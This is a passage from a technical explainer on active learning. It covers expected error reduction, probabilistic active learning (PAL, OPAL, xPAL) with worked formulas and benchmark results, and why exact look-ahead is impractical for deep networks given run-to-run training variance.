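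A smaller $c$ keeps the score closer to expected error reduction, which tends to do well in the first rounds but can be slow later. For example, Zhao and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 runs on an artificial problem with one input feature. Expected error reduction was the most efficient strategy at first but lost ground after about 100 labels because some runs got stuck.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that a learner using the weighted score will eventually reach the best classifier for the true model. The proof requires Bayesian updating and a prior that gives the true model nonzero probability, and it does not show how many labels the learner will need. Cycling through all the candidates can also lead to the best classifier, but they argue that this uses labels to learn details of the model that don't affect any prediction.

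The same team's *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (2021) replaces the maximum over classes with a smooth approximation and has a similar guarantee for finite sets of inputs and models. Its example has two possible models and one candidate to label. One model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.15, 0.4 and 0.45. A learner who is 95% sure of the first model predicts the first class. A third-class label would be the strongest evidence against that model, but it would lower the learner's confidence only to 81%, and the prediction wouldn't change unless confidence fell below 71%. The original score for labeling the candidate is therefore zero, even though there is a 5% chance that the second model is correct and the first class is the least likely. The smooth version gives the label a small positive value.

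Changing the loss is simpler. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) recommends strictly proper scoring rules, losses that a forecaster can minimise only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Log loss is one of them, so a label can have value under it without changing any predicted class.

### When a label is expected to do harm

For an ideal Bayesian learner, zero is the lowest possible gain. Let $a^*$ be the best prediction for an evaluation example now, $a_y$ the best prediction after learning that the candidate's label is $y$, and $Y'$ the example's own unknown class. Because $a_y$ is the best choice given $y$,

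$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(a_y, Y') \mid y\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[L(a^*, Y') \mid y\right] \quad \text{for every } y.$$

Averaging both sides over the possible labels gives

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(a_y, Y') \mid y\right] \le \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbb{E}\left[L(a^*, Y') \mid y\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(a^*, Y')\right],$$

and the right-hand side is the expected loss today. The learner could always ignore the answer and keep the old prediction, so on average the answer can't hurt. The two sides are equal when $a^*$ remains a best prediction after every answer, as in the cluster. Zhao and colleagues prove the result for zero-one loss, but the argument works for any loss. It applies only to the average, since a single answer, such as "B" in the cluster, can still raise the expected loss.

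Most classifiers don't meet the conditions. The program fits one set of parameters and treats the resulting probabilities as correct, but after retraining they may not average back to their old values. For example, a Parzen window classifier without a prior might evaluate a post with a total similarity of 3 to labelled baseball posts and 1 to labelled hockey posts. The estimated error for this post is 0.25. A candidate has a similarity of 0.5 to the post and a 0.5 probability of being about baseball. Labelling the candidate "baseball" would lower the post's estimated error to 0.222, while labelling it "hockey" would raise it to 0.333. The average is 0.278, so by this estimate, labelling the candidate would make the classifier's predictions worse.

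Consistent beliefs would rule this out. The post's probability of being about baseball is 0.75 now but would average 0.722 after the answer. Anyone who expects new evidence to lower a probability should already have lowered it. The same inconsistency can also work in the other direction and create gains that aren't real.

The proof averages over the learner's own beliefs, so it doesn't protect even the ideal learner when those beliefs are wrong. Suppose that 60% of documents like those in the cluster belong to class A. Calling all twenty "A" then gives 8 mistakes on average. The annotator will answer "B" 40% of the time, which brings the learner's probability to 0.5. If the learner then breaks the tie by tossing a coin, it makes 10 mistakes on average. Getting the label therefore raises the expected number of mistakes from 8 to 8.8. The same label would help if class B were in the majority,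 and the learner's expectation covers both possibilities.

### Treating the gain as a quantity to estimate

Evans and colleagues start from the true gain and treat it as an unknown quantity, to estimate from data like any other. They call it model retraining improvement. With $f_D$ for the classifier trained on the labelled data $D$, $R$ for its true risk and $p^*$ for the true class probabilities, the improvement from candidate $x$ is

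$$Q(x) = R(f_D) - \sum_y p^*(y \mid x)\, R\left(f_{D+(x,y)}\right).$$

$Q$ has the same form as the value of a label, $V(x)$, but uses the true probabilities where $V(x)$ uses the classifier's own. Evans and colleagues could calculate $Q$ exactly for an artificial problem with known distributions. Always choosing the candidate with the highest $Q$ gave the best learning curve, and always choosing the lowest gave the worst.

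In a real project, both $p^*$ and the risks are unknown. Evans and colleagues treat estimating each as a separate statistical problem with its own sources of error, which makes Roy and McCallum's procedure one of many possible estimators. In a large experimental comparison, one of Evans and colleagues' new algorithms performed strongly against standard strategies, while Roy and McCallum's approach did not. Evans and colleagues suggest that reducing bias may be important in practice.

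They also derive a guarantee that an unbiased estimator of $Q$, one that is right on average, should outperform random selection. This guarantee also needs a limit on the noise. Suppose two candidates would each lower the error rate by 1 percentage point, and the program estimates both perfectly. A third would raise the error rate by 5 points, and its estimate is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. All three estimates are unbiased, but the third candidate looks best half the time. The program's choices then raise the error rate by 2 points on average, while random selection would raise it by 1. Estimates based on a handful of labels are likely to be noisy, some candidates' more than others'.

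### Only one label ahead

Even a perfect estimate of $Q$ would describe only the next classifier. Under zero-one loss, labeling one document in the cluster does not lower the expected number of mistakes, but labeling two does, because there is a 20% chance that both answers will be "B", which would reverse the prediction for all twenty documents. The pair lowers the expected number of mistakes by 0.57, compared with 0.17 for one label from the cluster and one for the isolated document. A program that compares only single labels cannot identify the better pair.

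Kottke and colleagues tested a selection rule that used the true label of every example in the pool, so it had no estimation error. At each step, it chose the example that would leave the fewest mistakes on the pool and the labelled set combined. The rule was excellent early on for almost every dataset, but it did not give the best results on a dataset of steel plate faults, which they attribute to choosing one example at a time.

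Comparing pairs exactly is rarely affordable. With 1,000 candidates and two classes, each choice would take about two million retrained classifiers instead of 2,000.

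## How probabilistic active learning works

Suppose a classifier estimates that half the posts in one part of the pool are about baseball. If the estimate rests on two labelled posts, one about each sport, it is little better than a guess, and a third label could easily improve it. If it rests on 200 labelled posts, 100 about each sport, the true share is almost certainly close to half, and one more label will make hardly any difference. Uncertainty sampling gives candidates the same score in both cases because it uses only the estimated share.

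Expected error reduction separates these two cases, since an extra label shifts the first estimate much more than the second. But without a prior, it treats one baseball label out of one the same as six out of six. The estimated error is zero in both cases, so neither seems to need another label. In *Probabilistic Active Learning*, Krempl, Kottke and Spiliopoulou (2014) use the same pair of cases to argue against uncertainty sampling, and propose a strategy, PAL, whose score also depends on the number of labels. PAL treats both the candidate's label and the true probability of each class among similar examples as unknown. The score is the improvement in accuracy averaged over both unknowns.

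### Label statistics

PAL summarises the labels already seen near a candidate with two numbers, the label statistics $(n, \hat p)$. Here $n$ is the number of those labels, and $\hat p$ is the share of them that belong to the positive class, which is baseball in this example. The two neighbourhoods above have label statistics of (2, 0.5) and (200, 0.5).

If the examples fall into separate groups, the program can count the labels in the candidate's group. With continuous features, it adds up the labelled examples' similarities to the candidate, as a Parzen window classifier does. Suppose three labelled posts have similarities to the candidate of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the first and last are about baseball. Then $n$ is 1.5 and $\hat p$ is 1.0/1.5, or 0.67. The program can't recover $n$ from a probability alone, so the method suits classifiers that keep counts, such as naive Bayes, better than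 logistic regression.

Starting from a uniform prior, under which every value of the true probability $p$ is equally likely, the label statistics turn into a beta distribution:

$$p \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(n\hat p + 1,\; n(1-\hat p) + 1\right)$$

For (2, 0.5), the distribution is Beta(2, 2), with 95% of its probability between 0.09 and 0.91. For (200, 0.5), it is Beta(101, 101), and the 95% range narrows to 0.43–0.57.

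### From counts to an expected gain

The 2014 version computed the expected gain by numerical integration, with fifty steps for each candidate. Krempl, Kottke and Lemaire (2015), in *Optimised Probabilistic Active Learning (OPAL) For Fast, Non-Myopic, Cost-Sensitive Active Classification*, replaced the integration with an exact formula. They also allowed false positives and false negatives to have different costs, and let the program consider the gain from several labels at once.

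Let a false positive cost $\tau$ and a false negative cost $1-\tau$. The cheaper prediction is "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above $\tau$, and "negative" when it is below. OPAL assumes that the classifier applies this rule to the observed share $s$. If the true probability is $p$, the expected cost of each prediction in the neighbourhood is then

$$M_p(s) = \begin{cases} p\,(1-\tau) & s < \tau \\ \tau\,(1-\tau) & s = \tau \\ \tau\,(1-p) & s > \tau \end{cases}$$

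Now suppose the annotator labels $m$ more examples from the neighbourhood and $k$ of them turn out positive. For a given $p$, the number $k$ follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The observed share moves from $\hat p$ to $(n\hat p + k)/(n+m)$. The gain is the average fall in cost per label:

$$G(n,\hat p,\tau,m) = \frac{1}{m} \int_0^1 \mathrm{Beta}(p) \sum_{k=0}^{m} \mathrm{Bin}(k \mid m,p) \left[ M_p(\hat p) - M_p\!\left(\frac{n\hat p + k}{n+m}\right) \right] dp$$

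Every term in the integral is a power of $p$ times a power of $1-p$, and such integrals have a known solution in terms of the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions: $\Gamma(z+1) = z!$ for whole numbers. Write $a = n\hat p + k$ and $b = n(1-\hat p) + m - k$ for the positive and negative counts after the new labels. The closed form is

$$G(n,\hat p,\tau,m) = \frac{n+1}{m} \binom{n}{n\hat p} \left( I(0,0) - \sum_{k=0}^{m} I(m,k) \right)$$

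with

$$I(m,k) = \binom{m}{k} \times \begin{cases} (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{\Gamma(a+2)\,\Gamma(b+1)}{\Gamma(a+b+3)} & \text{if the new share is below } \tau \\[2ex] \tau(1-\tau)\,\dfrac{\Gamma(a+1)\,\Gamma(b+1)}{\Gamma(a+b+2)} & \text{if it equals } \tau \\[2ex] \tau\,\dfrac{\Gamma(a+1)\,\Gamma(b+2)}{\Gamma(a+b+3)} & \text{if it is above } \tau \end{cases}$$

To score a candidate, the program looks up $n$ and $\hat p$, puts them into the formula, and multiplies the result by the local density $d_x$, which is the candidate's average similarity to all examples, labelled and unlabelled. The density stands in for the number of future predictions that the label would affect. The program never retrains the classifier to compute this score.

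### Equal costs

With $\tau = 0.5$, each mistake adds a loss of 0.5, so the gain is half the expected fall in the error rate. In a neighbourhood with no labels, the classifier can only guess, so its expected loss is 0.5 × 1/2 = 1/4. After one label, it predicts the class it has seen, whose expected probability is 2/3, so the expected loss falls to 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/6. The gain is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

With six labels split evenly, the cost is again 1/4. One more label moves the expected probability of the leading class to 5/9, the cost becomes 0.5 × 4/9 = 2/9, and the gain is only 1/36. For any even split the closed form reduces to

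$$G(n, 0.5, 0.5, 1) = \frac{1}{4(n+3)}$$

In this case, the gain equals the variance of the beta distribution, so it measures the uncertainty about the true share. It is 0.05 for one baseball post and one hockey post, and 0.0012 for a hundred of each.

Krempl and colleagues give an example with one input feature and five candidates, which shows the count and the density at work:

| Candidate | Share $\hat p$ | Labels nearby $n$ | Density $d_x$ | Gain | Gain × density |
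|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.0278 | 0.00435 |
| B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.15 | 0.0011 | 0.00016 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.0459 | 0.00617 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.0737 | 0.00982 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0817 | 0.00164 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks A, D and E equally because their shares are all 0.5. OPAL ranks D first because there are already many labels near A, and few examples near E would benefit from a label. It also ranks C above A, although C's share is further from 0.5, because that share is based on little evidence.

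Given the uniform prior, the gain times the density is exactly the expected change in overall performance from one label if the examples fall into separate groups and a label affects only its own group. When neighbourhoods overlap, the product is an approximation, because the program calculates the gain only at the candidate's own position and assumes that multiplying by the density accounts for the label's effect elsewhere.

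### One label or several

Suppose both labels in a neighbourhood are positive, so $n = 2$ and $\hat p = 1$. The gain for $m = 1$ is zero, because even a negative label would leave the share of positives at 2/3 and the prediction unchanged. Two negative labels would produce a tie, which also gives no gain because both predictions are then equally good.

Three negative labels would lower the positive share to 2/5 and reverse the prediction. The belief is Beta(3, 1), so the chance of three negatives in a row is 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 = 1/20. After those labels, the expected probability of the positive class is 3/7, and switching the prediction lowers the expected cost from 0.5 × 4/7 to 0.5 × 3/7, a reduction of 1/14. The expected reduction is therefore 1/20 × 1/14 = 1/280, or 1/840 per label, which is about 0.0012. Krempl and colleagues report 0.0274 for this case, but their formula does not give that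 value.

With one label, averaging over the beta distribution of $p$ gives the same result as using its mean, so PAL's extra average amounts to adding one starting count per class, much like Chapelle's prior with a constant of 1. With several labels, the results differ because each negative label makes the next more likely. A learner that treated the mean of 0.75 as the true probability would ignore this and give three negatives in a row a 1.6% chance instead of 5%.

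OPAL calculates the gain per label for different values of $m$, up to the number of labels left in the budget, and keeps the highest. This partly solves the problem with the 21 documents, where no single label from the cluster could reverse a prediction but a pair could. The cluster has $n = 3$ and $\hat p = 2/3$, and its gain per label is highest at $m = 2$, at 0.0071. Multiplied by 20 documents, this is 0.143, compared with 0.083 for the isolated document, so OPAL starts with the cluster. However, it can combine labels only within one neighbourhood, so it would still miss a pair of candidates in different neighbourhoods that are useful only together.

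### Unequal costs and negative gains

Suppose a false positive costs 0.1 and a false negative costs 0.9, as might suit a screening test for a rare but dangerous disease. The classifier should then predict "positive" whenever the probability of a positive is above 0.1. Krempl and colleagues found that, with these costs, the gain from one label can be negative, reaching a low of −0.12 at $n = 1$ and $\hat p = 0.199$.

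The share of 0.199 is above the 0.1 threshold, so the classifier predicts "positive". A positive label would not change that prediction. A negative label would halve the share to 0.0995, and the classifier would switch to "negative". But the mean of the beta distribution would only drop from 0.40 to 0.30, still three times the threshold, so switching would raise the expected cost from 0.07 to 0.27. A negative label has a 60% chance, so the average increase from adding a label is 0.12.

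An ideal learner would never expect such a loss. It can arise in OPAL because the expected gain is calculated from the beta distribution, while the classifier is assumed to predict from the raw share. If the classifier compared the mean of 0.30 with the threshold instead, it would keep predicting "positive", and the label would have a gain of zero. The negative score is a reasonable forecast for the classifier that OPAL assumes, but correcting the classifier would be better than avoiding the label.

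Considering several labels weakens the effect, because one stray label then has less influence. With $\tau = 0.25$, the gain rises above zero in some neighbourhoods where the share is slightly above the threshold. With $\tau = 0.1$, it stays at or below zero in every neighbourhood classified as positive, and OPAL does not choose labels there. Krempl and colleagues predicted from this that looking several labels ahead would help most when the costs were moderately unequal.

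### Speed and first results

When the method looks one label ahead, the time to choose a candidate grows linearly with the size of the pool, as it does for uncertainty sampling. Searching for the best number of labels to look ahead multiplies this time by about $m \log m$, where $m$ is the remaining budget. The linear figure assumes that the program has already computed the densities, which requires comparing every pair of examples once if it uses a similarity function.

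The program also doesn't have to try every value of $m$, because Krempl and colleagues report from numerical experiments that the gain has a single peak as $m$ grows. In the example with two positive labels, however, the gain per label falls at $m = 4$ and recovers fully at $m = 5$, so it doesn't have a single peak. Skipping values still seems harmless, as an exhaustive search gave no significantly different results in their preliminary tests.

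The OPAL paper compared OPAL with other strategies on three artificial and five real datasets, using a Parzen window classifier, 40 labels and 100 random splits of each dataset. On an abalone dataset with 3,500 training examples, choosing all 40 labels took 0.7 seconds with uncertainty sampling, 1.0 with the one-label version of OPAL and 7.0 with the full version. The error-reduction methods were stopped on this dataset after a week. On a yeast dataset with 1,000 training examples, Chapelle's method took 500 seconds and OPAL took 3.

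The improvement in predictions was more modest. With equal costs and all 40 labels, OPAL had a lower cost than random selection in 62% of the paired runs, than uncertainty sampling in 61%, and than Chapelle's method in 74%. All three differences were statistically significant, but the splits of each dataset reuse the same examples, so the tests are weaker evidence than usual about new datasets. Krempl and colleagues were surprised that random selection was the best competitor overall.

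Looking several labels ahead helped most when costs were moderately unequal, as Krempl and colleagues had predicted. The full version beat the one-label version in 56% of runs at $\tau = 0.25$ and 57% at $\tau = 0.75$. At $\tau = 0.1$ and $0.9$, it had no significant advantage after 40 labels and was significantly worse after 10. They attributed the worse result after 10 labels to the full version having planned for 40.

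In another test, OPAL chose which examples to label using wrong values of $\tau$, and the cost was then measured with the right value. The right value usually gave the best results, and with some of the wrong ones the cost rose as more examples were labeled.

### More than two classes

OPAL handles only two classes. *Multi-Class Probabilistic Active Learning* (Kottke, Krempl and colleagues, 2016) extends it to any number of classes by replacing the beta distribution with a Dirichlet distribution and the binomial with a multinomial, which describes how $m$ labels may be divided among the classes. The label statistics become a list of counts $k_1, \dots, k_C$, one for each class.

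Their closed form is a long product, but it rearranges into something readable. Let $l$ be one way for the next $m$ labels to fall among the classes, and $\hat y$ the class with the largest count afterwards. The expected accuracy in the neighbourhood is

$$A(k,m) = \sum_{l} P(l \mid k)\; \frac{k_{\hat y} + l_{\hat y} + 1}{\sum_i (k_i + l_i + 1)}$$

and the gain per label is $\left(A(k,m) - A(k,0)\right)/m$, with $m$ chosen to make it as large as possible. As before, the program multiplies the gain by the density.

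For example, with three classes and no labels nearby, the expected accuracy is 1/3. One label raises it to 2/4, a gain of 0.167. With one label already present for each class, the next label raises the accuracy from 2/6 to 3/7, a gain of 0.095. With ten for each class, the gain is 0.020. A strategy that uses only the class shares would treat all three neighbourhoods as equally uncertain.

Kottke and colleagues tested each part of the score by removing it. One variant ignored the number of labels, another the shares and a third the density. The complete score generally worked best. Removing the density hurt results least and sometimes lowered the error. They attribute this to the fact that density predicts a label's influence less well as labels accumulate. On the yeast data with a Parzen window classifier, neither the shares nor the number of labels improved results without the other, but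 together they gave the lowest error.

They then compared the method, looking up to two labels ahead, with six others on six small datasets. With the Parzen window classifier, it had the lowest error after 20 labels on five of the six datasets. On the iris dataset, where the task is to distinguish three species of flower, it made an average of 3.9 mistakes on about 50 test flowers after 20 labels, against 9.9 for random selection and 12.5 for uncertainty sampling. Its average fell to 2.9 after 40 labels but rose to 5.8 after 60. On the sixth, a dataset of vehicles, random selection was best after 20 labels and margin sampling after 40 and 60.

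The calculation slows down as classes are added, because there are more possible combinations of labels to consider. With the nine classes of the yeast data, two labels can be combined in 45 ways, and choosing one example took 28 seconds, compared with about 1.2 for uncertainty sampling. On a dataset of bacterial proteins, the multi-class version of PAL took 4.6 seconds per choice, while a method based on expected error reduction took 519.

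Kottke, Krempl and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Active Learning for Active Class Selection*, apply the same approach to problems in which the program chooses a class and requests an example of it, rather than requesting a label for an existing example.

### Measuring the gain over the whole pool

Density is a crude measure of a label's influence, because two candidates with equally many neighbours can differ in how easily those neighbours' predictions would change. Kottke and colleagues addressed this with xPAL, released in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. xPAL drops the density and adds up the gain over an evaluation set, as expected error reduction does. The evaluation set contains every available example, labelled or not.

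As with Chapelle's prior, each class starts with a small count, here called $\alpha$. Write $p^{\alpha}_D(y \mid x)$ for the resulting class probabilities, given the labelled data $D$. Let $f_D$ be the current classifier, $D'$ the labelled data with candidate $x$ labelled $y$ added, and $E$ the evaluation set. The program chooses the candidate with the largest value of

$$\mathrm{xPAL}(x) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_y p^{\alpha}_D(y \mid x) \sum_{x' \in E} \sum_{y'} p^{\alpha}_{D'}(y' \mid x') \left[ L(f_D(x'), y') - L(f_{D'}(x'), y') \right]$$

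This resembles the value of a label from decision theory, except that xPAL uses the updated probabilities $p_{D'}$ to evaluate both the old and the new predictions. The earlier formula used the old probabilities to evaluate the old predictions.

Kottke and colleagues give two reasons for the change. If the two terms use different probabilities, a difference in estimated error may come from the new classifier or only from the new probabilities, and the score doesn't separate the two. They also assume that the annotator is reliable, so estimates based on more labels should be more accurate.

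The change removes the apparent harm in the earlier Parzen window example, where labelling a candidate with a similarity of 0.5 to a post raised the post's estimated error. The classifier would call that post "baseball" whichever label the candidate received, so the post adds zero to the candidate's score under xPAL.

Suppose another post has totals of 1.2 for baseball and 1.0 for hockey. If the same kind of candidate turns out to be about hockey, the totals become 1.2 and 1.5, and the prediction changes from baseball to hockey. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the updated probability of hockey exceeds that of baseball by 0.3/2.702, or 0.11. If the candidate has an even chance of being about hockey, the post adds about 0.056 to the sum for that candidate.

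Under zero-one loss, every reversed prediction adds to the xPAL score, so the gain is never negative. This way of counting is right for an ideal Bayesian learner, but for a kernel classifier it depends on the assumption that each label brings the estimates closer to the truth. Like the zero-one version of expected error reduction, xPAL also has the weakness of looking only one label ahead, so it assigns zero gain to a label that reverses no prediction.

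### Four strategies in one notation

Kottke and colleagues prove that three older strategies can be written with the same ingredients. In the notation above, with zero-one loss, they are:

$$\mathrm{EER}(x) = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_y p^{\epsilon}_D(y \mid x) \sum_{x' \in U} \sum_{y'} p^{\epsilon}_{D'}(y' \mid x')\, L(f_{D'}(x'), y')$$

$$\mathrm{PAL}(x) = d_x \sum_y p^{1}_D(y \mid x) \sum_{y'} p^{1}_{D'}(y' \mid x) \left[ L(f_D(x), y') - L(f_{D'}(x), y') \right]$$

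$$\mathrm{US}(x) = \sum_y p^{0}_D(y \mid x)\, L(f_D(x), y)$$

The superscript is the starting count for each class. Expected error reduction picks the example with the lowest score, while probabilistic active learning (PAL) and uncertainty sampling (US) pick the one with the highest. The PAL formula is for the version that looks one label ahead.

PAL's original equations used the old probabilities to score the old predictions, but the new form is equivalent because PAL evaluates only the candidate's own position. A new label adds exactly 1 to one of the counts there, so the updated probabilities average back to the old ones, and scoring the old predictions with either set gives the same result. At other positions, a new label adds only a fraction of a count, so the updated probabilities no longer average to the old ones and the choice of set affects the score.

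| Strategy | Where it measures error | What it measures | Starting count | Time to score one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xPAL | All examples | Fall in error | $\alpha$, by default 0.001 | $\lvert E \rvert \cdot C^2$ |
| PAL | The candidate, times density | Fall in error | 1 | $C^2$ |
| Expected error reduction | The unlabelled pool | Error that remains | 0, or $\epsilon$ with Chapelle's prior | $\lvert U \rvert \cdot C^2$ |
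| Uncertainty sampling | The candidate | Current error | 0 | $C$ |

$C$ is the number of classes, and the last column shows how the time grows, ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 examples, xPAL does up to a thousand times as much work per candidate as PAL, though it can skip every example whose prediction stays the same. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, Kottke and colleagues found xPAL about as fast as their PAL program, which they call inefficient.

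### How well xPAL performs

Kottke and colleagues tested xPAL on 29 datasets: 22 with numerical features, 5 with categorical features and 2 made up of software defect reports. Two of the 29, "seeds" and "seismic-bumps", have the same size and class proportions, and every strategy got identical results on both, so there are probably only 28 different datasets. Each strategy used a Parzen window classifier, started with no labels and could request up to 200. The researchers repeated this on 100 random splits, with 60% of the examples for training and 40% for testing. On 11 of the datasets, the pool ran out before 200 labels, so the strategies differed only in the order of their requests.

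The table gives the error rate averaged over the whole labelling run for six of the datasets, chosen to include xPAL's best and worst results.

| Dataset | xPAL | PAL | Expected error reduction | Uncertainty sampling | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel plate faults | 5.6% | 8.4% | 12.7% | 8.5% | 12.8% |
| Bankruptcy | 1.2% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Iris | 8.4% | 8.0% | 12.3% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
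| Ionosphere | 15.2% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Monks | 16.9% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Diabetes | 30.3% | 31.1% | 30.9% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

xPAL had a lower average error than random selection on every dataset except diabetes. PAL was its strongest competitor. At the strictest significance level, xPAL beat PAL on 18 datasets and lost on 3. The gap was clearest on categorical data such as the bankruptcy records, where PAL did worse than random selection. Kottke and colleagues suspect that density is hard to estimate for such data, which would explain why a method without a density weight did better.

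Expected error reduction had a higher average error than random selection on 18 of the 29 datasets. This is weaker evidence against the method than it appears, because Kottke and colleagues used Chapelle's version, which they write with zero-one loss, and did not include the log-loss version that had worked for Roy and McCallum. The comparison suggests that, under zero-one loss, performance depends heavily on how the program accounts for the old predictions.

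The starting count $\alpha$ made little difference to xPAL's average rank on the numerical datasets, which stayed between 3.27 and 3.63 across the values tested, although other values were significantly better than the default on some datasets. The formula helps explain this. Adding the same count to every class never changes which class leads, so $\alpha$ doesn't affect which predictions reverse. It changes only how much each reversal counts and how likely each label seems. A small $\alpha$ gives more weight to reversals in places with few labels nearby, which encourages exploration.

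All these results come from classifiers that supply label statistics directly. A deep network does not count the labels near each example, and its class probabilities can be unreliable. Kottke and colleagues suggest computing similarities from a network's learned features, which would make it possible to count nearby labels without retraining the network for every candidate.

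## Why exact look-ahead is impractical for deep networks

A deep network computes class probabilities from an image or text using many layers of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by measuring the loss on a small group of training examples, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the loss, and repeating this thousands of times. Exact expected error reduction requires a full training run for each possible label of each candidate.

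### Counting the retrainings

Mussmann and colleagues tested their own approximation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and their set-up shows what the exact calculation would involve. They had 5,000 labelled images to begin with, a pool of 40,000 and a separate evaluation set of 5,000. Each training processed 3 million images, since the network sees every labelled image many times. To choose a single label, the exact method would need

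$$40{,}000 \times 10 = 400{,}000 \text{ trainings}, \qquad 400{,}000 \times 3{,}000{,}000 = 1.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ image passes.}$$

The retrained networks would also have to classify the evaluation set, which adds 2 billion predictions, or one for every 600 training passes. Nearly all of the work with networks is therefore training, whereas with naive Bayes the larger part was reclassifying the pool.

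In *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (Jung, Salehi and Schmeink, 2026), a laptop training a similar network on CIFAR-10 processed roughly 6,600 images a second. At that speed, 1.2 trillion passes would take nearly six years. A machine a hundred times as fast would still need three weeks for one label.

Sampling 250 candidates at random, instead of using all 40,000, reduces the count to 2,500 trainings. Roy and McCallum also sampled candidates, and they tried every possible label for each one. Trying only the most likely label would take 250 trainings, or about 32 hours on the laptop. If computing time were the only obstacle, this version might be worth running when labels are very expensive.

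### Models with exact updates

Look-ahead began with models that can absorb one more example almost for free, such as naive Bayes, which only has to increase some word counts. Gaussian processes, which predict a number together with its uncertainty, have an exact update too. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2025), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the standard formula for the variance of the prediction at a point $x$:

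$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top \mathbf{K}^{-1} \mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here $k$ is a function that gives the assumed covariance between the outputs at two points, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ lists the covariances between $x$ and each observed point, and $\mathbf{K}$ holds the covariances among the observed points. The observed values do not appear in the formula. A program can therefore work out how much an observation at $x^*$ would reduce the variance elsewhere before anyone makes the observation. If $c(x,x^*)$ is the current covariance between the two predictions, and the measurements have no noise, the new variance is

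$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma^2(x) - \frac{c(x,x^*)^2}{\sigma^2(x^*)}.$$

Suppose the variances at $x$ and $x^*$ are both 1 and the covariance is 0.8. Observing the value at $x^*$ lowers the variance at $x$ to 0.36, whatever that value is. The result is exact as long as the settings of $k$ stay fixed, but in practice programs usually re-tune them as data arrive.

The formula covers regression, and class labels don't fit its assumptions. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, adapted a look-ahead method for Gaussian processes to classify handwritten digits, and it did no better than random selection. They also point out that networks generally outperform the simple models for which look-ahead is feasible, so a network with a query strategy that needs little computation can beat a simple model with a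 sophisticated strategy.

Gradient descent has no comparable formula. In Mussmann and colleagues' set-up, training takes 46,875 steps, and an image added to the first 5,000 would be used in about 600 of them. After the first of those 600, every step starts from slightly different weights, so the only exact way to find the final weights is to run all the steps.

### When one label matters less than chance

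Each training run produces a different network because the starting weights and the order of the images are random. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of several training lengths, changing only the random seed. After 64 passes through the training data, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. After four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) reports similar variation across 500 seeds, with accuracies around 90.5% as common as those around 91.0%.

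The effect of one label is far smaller. In *One Loop, Two Gains* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2026), margin sampling on the Tiny-ImageNet photographs raised accuracy from 10.6% with 1,000 labels to 22.8% with 5,000, an average of about 0.003 percentage points per label.

A researcher would have to train 5,000 networks with the label and 5,000 without it to measure a gain of 0.003 points with a standard error of the same size, when single runs vary by 0.15 points. A label with ten times the average gain would still require 50 networks with it and 50 without, again for a standard error as large as the gain. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) states that estimating one example's effect to within $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trainings, so halving the error quadruples the number of trainings.

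If the network were trained only once per candidate, selection would depend mostly on random variation between training runs. Among 40,000 equally good candidates whose scores vary by chance, the top score is typically about four standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the top candidate would show a spurious gain of 0.6 points, which is 200 times the average value of a label.

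The problem may be less severe than this, because Jordan also found that most of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set, not from real differences in quality. In the longest trainings, the networks that did best on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about 20 times smaller than the variance in test accuracy, which makes the standard deviation about 0.03 points. That is still ten times the average effect of a label. Expected error reduction also has to use a finite evaluation set, so the extra variation in test accuracy still partly applies to it. But it adds up expected losses instead of counting mistakes, and those sums may vary less than accuracy does.

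Research on how training examples influence a model's predictions gives more direct evidence. The usual standard for measuring this influence is to remove one example and retrain, whereas look-ahead adds one and retrains. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared the resulting scores across training runs that differed in starting weights, data order or batch size. The average correlations ranged from 0.004 to 0.147, so an example's influence in one run barely predicted its influence in another. These scores each concern a single test example, and summing over thousands would average out some of the noise.

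Getting reliable values takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, tests the effect of leaving out each of 50 chosen text passages, one at a time, when training a small language model. Measuring these 50 effects took 2,550 training runs, with 50 seeds for each passage.

Fixing the random seed, so that both trainings start from the same weights and see the same images in the same order, would not reliably remove this variation. Jordan repeated an earlier experiment in which changing a single bit of the starting weights, a smaller disturbance than adding a labelled image, was enough to produce the full run-to-run variation in predictions, though the result depended on the length of training.

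Shorter training runs would use less compute but increase the noise. After four passes over the training data, Jordan's networks varied more in test accuracy than chance in the choice of test examples could explain, which suggests that some runs produced better networks than others.

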